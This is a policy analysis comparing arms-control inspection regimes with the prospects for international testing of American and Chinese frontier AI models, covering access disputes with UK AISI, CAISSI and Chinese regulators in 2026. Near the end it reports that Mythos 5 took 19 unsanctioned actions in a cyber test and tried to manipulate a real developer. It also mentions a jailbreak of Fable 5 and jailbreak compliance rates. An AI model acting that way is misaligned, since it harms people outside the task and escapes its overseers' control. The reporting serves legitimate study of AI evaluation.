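Chemical inspectors look for particular molecules, which an instrument can identify by comparing a sample with a library of known substances. The OPCW's library held 4,711 chemical species for its main method at the end of 2024. Inspectors can also look for signs of large-scale production. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and making that much requires raw materials, storage tanks and waste treatment, all of which leave records. A factory would have to account for any unexplained deliveries of a Schedule 2 chemical.

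Inspectors find far fewer such clues in biology. A few cells can grow into a large stock within days, so inspectors learn little from an inventory. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can sterilise it between batches. Many dangerous organisms occur in nature, and a laboratory may lawfully keep them to develop treatments. An inspector who finds anthrax still has to work out what the laboratory intends to do with it. A biological sample can also reveal far more than a chemical one, because a company's production strain may be its most valuable asset, and anyone with a little of it can grow more.

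Frontier models resemble the biological case because weights, like cells, are easy to copy, and the same skill can find a weakness in a computer network to repair it or to attack it. Evaluators have one large advantage over biological inspectors, since they can run a model and measure what it can do instead of guessing from the equipment around it. They still cannot tell from a test what the model's owner plans to do with it.

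## What decided whether rivals accepted inspection

The United States and China both admit inspectors to chemical plants, and in 1988 the Soviet Union let Americans monitor the gate of a missile factory. The same governments have refused inspections whose written terms were less intrusive. The table compares ten cases. "Cost of refusing" means what a government would have lost by staying out, apart from bad publicity.

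| Case | Balance between the rivals | What was inspected | Who inspected | Reciprocity | Protection of secrets | Cost of refusing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | Mines, plants, laboratories | International authority | Same final rules, but Soviet concessions first | American knowledge released in stages | None | Refused |
| Complete test ban, 1958–63 | United States ahead | Sites of suspicious tremors | Foreign teams | Equal | A yearly limit on visits | No complete ban | Refused; partial ban without inspections |
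| Nuclear voluntary offers, 1980 and 1989 | United States far ahead of China | Civilian plants | IAEA | Neither offer depended on the other | Military sites left out | Weaker case for the NPT; for China, perhaps harder imports | Accepted, few inspections |
| Missiles (INF), 1987 | Roughly equal | Listed bases, one factory gate each | Each other | Equal | No access to unlisted sites | No missile ban | Accepted until 2001 |
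| Measuring large nuclear tests, 1988–90 | Roughly equal | Announced explosions | Each other | Equal | A filter on the measuring cable | 1974 treaty stays unratified | Accepted |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | Both had surplus plutonium | Material from warheads | IAEA | Equal | Information barrier | None | Abandoned |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | United States far ahead of China | Tremors, sound, air; later, suspicious sites | Vienna organisation | Equal | Vote before any visit | Little | Stations accepted, inspections not in force |
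| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Neither wanted the weapons | Commercial plants, stockpiles | OPCW | Equal | Managed access | Lost trade | Accepted |
| Biological protocol, 2001 | Neither admitted having weapons | Laboratories, production plants | New international body | Equal | Managed access | None | Refused |
| New START, 2011–23 | Roughly equal | Missiles and bases | Each other | Equal | Covers over warheads | Less knowledge of the other side | Accepted, then stopped |

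Military parity probably matters most when inspectors would see the thing the rivals are competing over, as they would if they evaluated frontier models. The superpowers inspected each other's missiles only once their forces were about equal, and Khrushchev turned inspectors away partly to hide how weak his forces were. China accepted nuclear inspectors, chemical inspectors and seismic stations while it was far behind the United States in most kinds of weapon, but none of them showed outsiders the forces in which it was behind.

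Whether rivals accepted inspection depended less on equal treatment than one might expect. The Baruch Plan would eventually have bound everyone to the same rules, but it failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over who should go first. The United States later opened reactors to inspection to win over its allies, without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. Who does the inspecting doesn't seem to matter much either, since countries have admitted both international officials and a rival's officers.

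### Enough to catch cheating, not enough to help a rival

The most developed theory of these outcomes is in Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They argue that rivals make few agreements because inspectors see more than they need to check compliance. Fear of cheating cannot explain the shortage on its own, since a government that wanted to prove its honesty could let its rival inspect.

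In their model, one state could build new weapons and another wants to stop it. In each round the second state proposes how to settle whatever they are disputing. The first decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm secretly, which costs money and may fail. If the second state catches it, it can respond with sanctions, an attack or weapons of its own. A deal that depends on inspectors has to meet two requirements:

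- Transparency: inspectors must be likely enough to catch secret arming that it isn't worth trying.
- Security: inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather use the information against the host than keep the deal.

The first requirement sets a minimum level of inspection and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. If spies and satellites already satisfy the first requirement, the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

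A simplified example with invented numbers shows both possibilities. Let p be the probability that inspectors catch a violation. Suppose the host gains 6 if it cheats and escapes notice, and loses 4 if it is caught. Cheating doesn't pay when

6(1 − p) ≤ 4p, so p ≥ 0.6

Suppose also that the deal is worth 5 to the inspecting state. More thorough inspections reveal more by accident, so let the value of exploiting that information be 6p. The inspecting state keeps the deal when

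6p ≤ 5, so p ≤ 0.83

Any level of inspection between 60% and 83% would satisfy both states. If the inspections took place at a site full of other secrets, where exploiting the information is worth 10p, the maximum would fall to 50%. That is below the 60% minimum, so no level would satisfy both states.

Hiding the other secrets better would raise the maximum, and reducing the gain from cheating would lower the minimum. If undetected cheating gained the host only 3, a 43% chance of detection would be enough, and the second site would have an acceptable range of 43% to 50%. For the same reason, Coe and Vaynman note, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. An AI body that only reports what models can do would also need less monitoring, because a company gains less by hiding a model from it than by secretly breaking a ban.

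The model implies that if inspection revealed nothing beyond whether each side was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, neither would be militarily worse off than it would be without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that hid the programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

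Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could hardly miss them. Limits on armies or aircraft would have needed inspectors, and the powers never agreed on any. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". France was relying on a British promise of help against Germany and would have learned that Britain had little ability to keep it.

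The CIA saw the same problem in 1951. In an estimate that Coe and Vaynman quote in the appendix to their article, it found that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room to hide things but would also reveal more American secrets. It recommended keeping technical specifications from inspectors. In the same appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that inspect each other, and find that a deal fails if inspection is too revealing for either one.

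The theory is harder to test than these examples suggest, because how much an inspection gives away is partly a matter of opinion. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals objected to inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The factories held the same secrets as before, but the leaders now thought exposure mattered less. A researcher who already knows that a negotiation failed can usually find an official who feared exposure. Coe and Vaynman rely on documents from the time, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

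### Whether the rivals wanted a deal

The model also assumes that both states would gain from a deal. The Trilateral Initiative had a promising way to protect warhead secrets, but it ended because neither new government wanted the result enough. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, therefore asks why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce their agreements.

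*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) is the most pessimistic account. Trachtenberg argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to upset the order that stability protects. That could explain why Russia abandoned inspections in 2023, but it does not explain how Washington and Moscow agreed on the INF Treaty.

*What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that Cold War arms control was partly a joint effort by the superpowers to contain challenges to their dominance. This fits the NPT well. It also fits the 1963 test ban, which China believed was aimed at China. Washington and Beijing might likewise cooperate to keep dangerous AI away from criminals or smaller states. But they have no third frontier power to restrain now, so this motive is probably weaker than in the 1960s.

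*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) finds that policymakers have used arms control to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival, often all at once. A government looking for advantage will propose inspections that burden its rival more than itself. The order of concessions in Baruch's plan had that effect, whether or not he intended it.

### Telling military from civilian use

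A second theory, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, concerns dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses. They first ask whether an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. If not, inspectors have to look more closely. They then ask how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If it is everywhere, inspectors who come to check one use will see many others. In the numerical example, the first answer sets the minimum level of inspection and the second sets the maximum.

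This gives four groups:

- Easy to tell apart and narrowly used, such as long-range missiles in silos. States can often rely on satellites, and the prospects for agreement are best.
- Hard to tell apart but narrowly used, such as nuclear material. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them, because a reactor reveals little about the rest of the armed forces.
- Easy to tell apart but widely used, such as warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors can go.
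- Hard to tell apart and widely used, such as drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe call this group a "dead zone" for arms control.

The study covered 24 kinds of weapon technology, some of which changed groups over time. Five ended up in the dead zone, and the only agreement covering any of those five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Space technology is their best evidence, because it changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1967 satellites were rare and had fairly obvious purposes, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite for repairs could also sabotage it, and both armies and companies depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, Moscow wanted the American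 Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Those talks had already stalled when US-Soviet relations got worse in 1979.

Chemical weapons fit the theory less neatly. Most of the economy depends on the chemical industry, and a plant that makes pesticides can look much like one that makes weapons, yet inspectors visit thousands of eligible sites in turn. The theory attributes this to the narrow military use of chemical weapons, which meant inspectors were unlikely to learn much about a country's other forces. Inspections could still expose trade secrets, a problem the industry helped solve by shaping how inspections were done.

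Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect limits on military AI to fail. They suggest regulating how states use such technologies instead of which ones they have. Their prediction about AI is an extrapolation, because their cases exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, which is how they describe AI. They acknowledge that including those technologies would have made their theory look stronger than it is, since states often had little reason to limit them.

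Later writers are somewhat more hopeful about the hardware. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places the compute used for training between missile silos and biotechnology in ease of inspection. A large data centre is a visible industrial plant that needs chips, power and cooling, but the same machines may serve companies, spies and soldiers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also favours checking compute, since frontier developers can't do without it. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), finds workable ways to check some AI agreements, but severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

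*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers, turns broad goals into specific, checkable claims and acknowledges that some of the methods are much less mature than others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification techniques, warns that legal and commercial objections or concerns about sovereignty may block an agreement before technical limits do.

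An evaluation body would not have to separate military models from civilian ones, which is one of the two dual-use problems, because it would test every frontier model it received, whatever the purpose. The exposure problem would remain, and in one respect it is worse than with warheads. An inspector can learn that a container holds plutonium without learning how the bomb works, but an evaluator's findings about what a model can do are themselves valuable to a rival.

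Daley expects this to create a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about the results. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which makes the other side more afraid of spying. Better analytical tools may not help, because software that finds violations in harmless-looking data can find other secrets there too. He also warns that the leading country may refuse any agreement if it believes its lead could become permanent. Advance warning would then help only the country that is behind.

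### The WHO in Wuhan

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced a similar problem outside arms control when it tried to find out how the COVID-19 pandemic began. International health rules allow it to offer help and request information, but not to enter a country uninvited. China therefore negotiated the terms of the experts' visit before they arrived.

The international team spent four weeks in Wuhan in January and February 2021, the first two in quarantine. It worked with a Chinese team of equal size and mostly reviewed research that Chinese scientists had already done. The visitors asked for anonymised records of 174 early patients but received summaries instead. They spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, too little time to audit it. The joint report in March called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". When it was released, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom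 Ghebreyesus, said that this possibility needed more investigation and that the team had struggled to get raw data. In July China rejected a second phase that would have included laboratory audits.

In June 2025, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens said the available evidence suggested that COVID-19 had spread naturally from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about research and safety at the city's laboratories. Other governments had not given the WHO their intelligence reports on the origins of COVID-19 either.

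By then the United States was leaving the WHO. President Trump had ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. He blamed the WHO's handling of the pandemic, what he saw as its lack of independence from member states, and the size of American payments. He had first given notice of withdrawal in July 2020, before the team travelled to Wuhan, so the mission cannot have been the original cause. But the team's weak access did not help convince the US government that the WHO was independent of China.

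Coe and Vaynman's theory only partly explains this case. China had little military information to protect in hospital records, but it could expect blame if the records pointed to a laboratory or a badly run market. It also lost very little by refusing. An AI evaluation body with no right to demand anything could likewise end up publishing a cautious report on a restricted test while the other power accuses it of bias.

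### The conditions that survive

No single condition explains every case, but five of them still look useful after the comparison:

- Each government gets something it wants, from its rival or from the wider agreement. The INF Treaty removed the other side's missiles, for example. Against this, the United States and China both host test-ban monitoring stations under a treaty that neither has ratified, for fairly little in return.
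- Inspectors can answer a narrow question without seeing much else, as they do in chemical plants. The Trilateral Initiative had a promising way to do this and still failed. The biological protocol also offered managed access, though it protected biodefence secrets less well.
- Neither side has to reveal a weakness or give up an advantage first. The United States and China joined the chemical treaty on the same day. But the United States opened its reactors alone, and for three years other countries accepted chemical industry inspections while American plants had none.
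- Staying out has a price, such as lost chemical exports. No outsider threatened the superpowers with a penalty if they refused to inspect each other's missiles, so this condition isn't always necessary.
- The host keeps some control, for instance by listing the sites or rejecting individual inspectors. Members of the chemical treaty gave up the right to refuse challenge inspections, which contradicts this, although nobody has yet requested one.

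Even an agreement that meets all five can collapse if relations deteriorate, as New START did. But China kept receiving chemical inspectors through years of worsening relations with the United States.

Ten cases are too few to show which conditions matter. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, so most combinations have no example. The cases also aren't independent, because the same few governments appear repeatedly and negotiators copied earlier treaties. All ten are well known because they succeeded or failed conspicuously. The table leaves out proposals that officials dropped before anyone outside heard of them, so refusal may be much more common than it appears here.

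### What carries over to AI

Wasil and colleagues draw lessons for AI from a similar set of agreements. They consider strong verification essential, citing the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed more than 50,000 people. They recommend reserving some seats for the leading AI powers and ensuring that every region is represented. They also warn about requiring consensus for every decision. Russia has used that rule to obstruct updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on arms and dual-use exports.

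They would also give the body strong technical staff and a role in beneficial research, partly to attract good scientists. Lilienthal's consultants had raised the same concern about recruitment in 1946. Sharing the benefits of that research could attract countries without frontier models, but it would be a weaker incentive for the United States and China, which already have the best models. Enforcement would be even harder. The nuclear and chemical agencies refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

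The record only partly supports Wasil and colleagues, who expect governments to accept more intrusion when they see more danger. The Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in late 1962, but a few months later they still couldn't agree on inspections for a complete test ban.

A common objection to all these comparisons is that software can be copied at almost no cost. Inspectors could watch a missile being cut up and know that it was gone, but a company that deletes a model in front of witnesses may have another copy. Timing also matters more for software because, as Daley points out, a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning.

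The objection is a good reason not to base an AI agreement on counting or destroying models. It matters less to why governments admit outsiders. Running a large model also still takes scarce chips. Copying makes evaluation easier in one way, because results from one copy apply to every identical copy until someone retrains it or changes its safeguards. But copying also makes theft much more serious than it was at the Votkinsk missile factory, where a spy might have learned some secrets but could not have taken a working missile.

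## Who may test American and Chinese frontier models today

American companies let government testers examine many of their models before release, but no federal law makes them do so. Chinese companies must satisfy a regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public, but the regulator mostly checks what the chatbot is willing to say, which reveals little about what the model can do. These were the main testers in early December 2026:

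| Tester | What it tests | Access before release | Can it insist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department's testing centre | Models from five American companies; released Chinese models | Yes, for American models | No |
| US security agencies | American models with advanced cyber skills | Yes, for up to 30 days | No |
| UK AISI | American models by agreement; Chinese open-weight models | Usually | No |
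| European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market | Not usually | Yes |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | One company's internal controls | Promised | No |
| China's internet regulator | Chatbots offered to the Chinese public | Yes | Yes |

### Washington's testing centre

The Commerce Department's centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and was renamed CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. The last change apparently followed President Trump's 29 September order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

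CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. When Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers frequently supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This access is close to the minimum that a multilateral body would need from American companies.

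The companies can still refuse access. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three specialists, two of them former government AI officials, write that a company grants access at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. The centre also has less money than its British counterpart. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit, calls the British body the best-funded government agency that regularly does this work.

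The centre's official duties would make it an awkward partner for an international evaluator. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre should "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards. The centre could still cooperate, since testing a model is not the same as regulating it, but other members of a multilateral body would probably wonder which of these duties it put first.

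A multilateral body would also find it hard to know whom to negotiate with in Washington. The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. That month Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon official and the head of the federal personnel office. Lee and Hedlin describe Chinese oversight as divided among agencies, which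 is now fairly true of US oversight too.

### The government's first look

The security agencies have a separate route to the most capable models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for dealing with developers before they release a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

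Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the framework should work:

1. The agencies build a classified test of advanced cyber skills and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, which also helps set the standard, decides whether a model has crossed it and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets the model.
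4. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order explicitly creates no licence or permit requirement. The order still puts any foreign evaluator at a disadvantage. Because the threshold is classified, an outside body could not check whether officials had applied it correctly and might never learn which models exceeded it. The order also has no published criteria for trusted partners, so it is unclear whether an international body would qualify.

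### What the British testers receive

UK AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, also works through voluntary agreements. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that by October 2025 developers had given the institute what it called deep system access. The government rarely says which models this covers. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from four American companies. A minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

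The institute has tested, for example, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. The testers put a model in a cyber range, an imitation corporate network, and count how often it can complete an attack on its own. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on one range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later a newer version finished the same range in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also finished a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

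The improvement from three to six may be luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, the second would beat the first by three or more successes about one time in eight. The result on the second range is better evidence of improvement, because every earlier model had failed there. The testers could compare the versions only because Anthropic supplied successive versions of the model. A body that tested only major releases would not get these.

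### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering two models it had launched that week, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive suspended access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, without trying to sort its customers by nationality, and left its other models running.

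The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, essentially by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that companies could hardly release any models if the government recalled every one with such a narrow weakness.

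Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government's evidence is not public. The government may have had another motive for its order. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. But that dispute was easing in parts of the government by June, so it doesn't clearly explain the order.

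*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the order's legal basis as concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. American controls had previously concentrated on the chips and tools used to make AI. The Associated Press called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models, in a story that Broadband Breakfast carried as *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

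American export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guidance, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, warns that the rule can apply to foreign staff and contractors who use a controlled model even indirectly, for example through an office program that automatically sends it requests.

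The Commerce Department exempted some American institutions from the restrictions early on. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 to customers on 1 July, and both models were back about three weeks after the order, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. IT Pro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* also reports that the government lifted the controls.

The order that applied to customers also applied to foreign evaluators. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Its staff are mostly foreign nationals under American law, and Anthropic mentions no exception for allied governments in its account of the directive, so the institute presumably lost access on 12 June. It had access to Mythos 5 again by 25 July, when it began a four-day exercise with seven models, so the interruption lasted at most about six weeks.

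The institute ran Mythos 5 without safety filters in that exercise. Across 122 attempts by the seven models, the testers found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer outside the test. Companies have a good safety reason to be selective about evaluators, since a badly isolated test could harm people outside it.

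The wording of the June order matters more to a multilateral body than how long the order lasted. The order also applied to foreign nationals in the United States, so moving the body's laboratory there would not have helped. It suspended all access, so letting evaluators query the model on Anthropic's own servers would not have helped either. An all-American team could have continued once the Commerce Department allowed it, but other countries would then have had to rely on Americans to test American models. The body would need an export licence or a standing exemption for its staff before it could rely on a company's promise of access.

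### Britain loses access and gets it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the company had already given the model to American testing organisations but not to UK AISI, the first time any developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access.

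Bloomberg later reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported a second refusal by Anthropic within a month. The policy seems to have been new or unevenly applied, because UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September.

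The European Union had waited longer for access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. Since August 2026 the European Commission, unlike Britain, has been able to demand access to general-purpose models on the EU market and to fine companies that refuse. But a company can keep its strongest model off that market, or use it only internally.

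The White House restored Britain's access to new AI models for safety testing in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III with helping to restore access. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

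Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute had predicted in September that more refusals would follow, because Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset. He thought Washington could come to see a British-led network of testers with early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal suggests that he was too pessimistic, at least about Britain. But Britain is one of America's closest allies, and its institute is better funded than the American one. A body with Chinese staff would have to ask for the same access without either advantage.

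### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, relies on companies to arrange their own oversight. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISSI, did not sign. The two-page text calls for four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use
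- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The Accord creates no legal duty. It also has no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both pass audits whose results can't be compared.

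At a meeting with officials on 3 December, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The companies also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees "will aim to" have met by then.

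These auditors would mostly check whether a company's controls work as intended. This would not show how dangerous the model would be if those controls failed. The auditors' independence is also uncertain because the companies will hire them. The Council on Foreign Relations article raises the same worry about a proposed American regulator funded by the industry, and compares it to the credit-rating agencies that issuers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed such a regulator in July. Its reviews would take up to 30 days and would be voluntary at first, but would later be required for release in the United States. The article predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept the regulator's judgements as an international standard.

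Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and watch it develop models, could see more than visiting auditors. They could notice a stronger model kept for internal use or a safety test that staff skipped. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to the idea in September, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic then agreed with the consultancy Accenture to place AI specialists inside the company. An international body might eventually ask to read such evaluators' reports, which would be easier than placing its own staff there. The reports' value would depend on who paid the evaluators and whether the company could edit what they wrote.

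### Oversight in China

Under rules from August 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. No American agency can require this. Chinese officials can also ask where the training data came from and how the model works, and the company has to cooperate.

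However, the assessment is mainly about content. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, companies had to write at least 2,000 test questions, and the model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. It also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. The risks listed in the standard included subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. A model could pass these tests and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The 2023 rules also exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they do not cover internal use.

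Officials have sometimes checked models in person. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the regulator was testing models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot, and that an employee at one firm described a team carrying out the audit in the company's conference room. The state also has a more permanent presence at some companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got to appoint one of its three directors. Neither arrangement shows that officials routinely follow training runs or test for dangerous abilities, though they could presumably learn a good deal if they asked.

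China has no single institute that does what CAISI or UK AISI does. The nearest equivalents are state-backed research laboratories. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of recent frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and deception. It concluded that none had crossed its "red lines", the thresholds for intolerable risk. The laboratory was studying much the same risks as the Western institutes, which may help the two sides agree on tests. But it is a research organisation and cannot order companies such as Alibaba to hand over a model.

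The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the national institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, including the Shanghai laboratory, Tsinghua University and a research academy under the industry ministry. Foreign evaluators can discuss methods with it and probably pass messages through it. They would still have to persuade the company and whichever ministries had a say to give them access to an unreleased model.

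### Chinese models without Chinese permission

Foreigners have learned most of what they know about Chinese models by testing the models themselves. CAISI has evaluated the DeepSeek and Kimi models, as well as GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI could measure the models' safeguards as well as their abilities. In September 2025 it reported that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek could not have prevented the test or asked to see the results before publication.

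Chinese testers have no equivalent access to American models, because the leading American companies keep their weights secret and do not offer their services in China. This weakens Beijing's position in any exchange of access, since Washington can already get much of what an evaluation agreement would provide by downloading Chinese models. China would have to offer what downloads leave out, mainly unreleased models and training records. The records could show whether developers had trained a model on the outputs of American ones. Downloads also omit the filters and monitoring on a company's own service, so the service may be safer than the downloaded model.

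Chinese companies' current practice of releasing their weights is also a commercial choice. If they began to keep their best weights secret, as American companies do, foreign testers would lose access even if no government had refused it. The Chinese government would then have more to offer in negotiations, and the US government would have more reason to want a deal.

### The network of national institutes

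The national testers already have an international network, but it works very differently from an inspectorate. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. China has not joined.

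Members had run three joint exercises by July 2025, mainly to compare their methods. In the first, several institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in test setup could noticeably change the score. The second covered ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and that people had to check the work when one AI model graded another's answers. The third tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

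These results would help an evaluation body, which could not publish a credible comparison of American and Chinese models if its own laboratories disagreed about how to run the test. But the first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so the institutes could cooperate without asking a company for secrets. The exercises provide little evidence about whether members would share an unreleased model.

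Agreements between pairs of institutes haven't settled who may test these models. The AI Security Institute in London and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, yet the White House could still ask companies to withhold models from the British in 2026. Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia is more modest, covering good practice and research findings.

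China could join the network's work on testing methods at fairly little risk to either side, especially if the tests used open-weight models. American officials might object to teaching a rival how to measure models' cyber skills, though much of this research is already public.

### What else stands in the way

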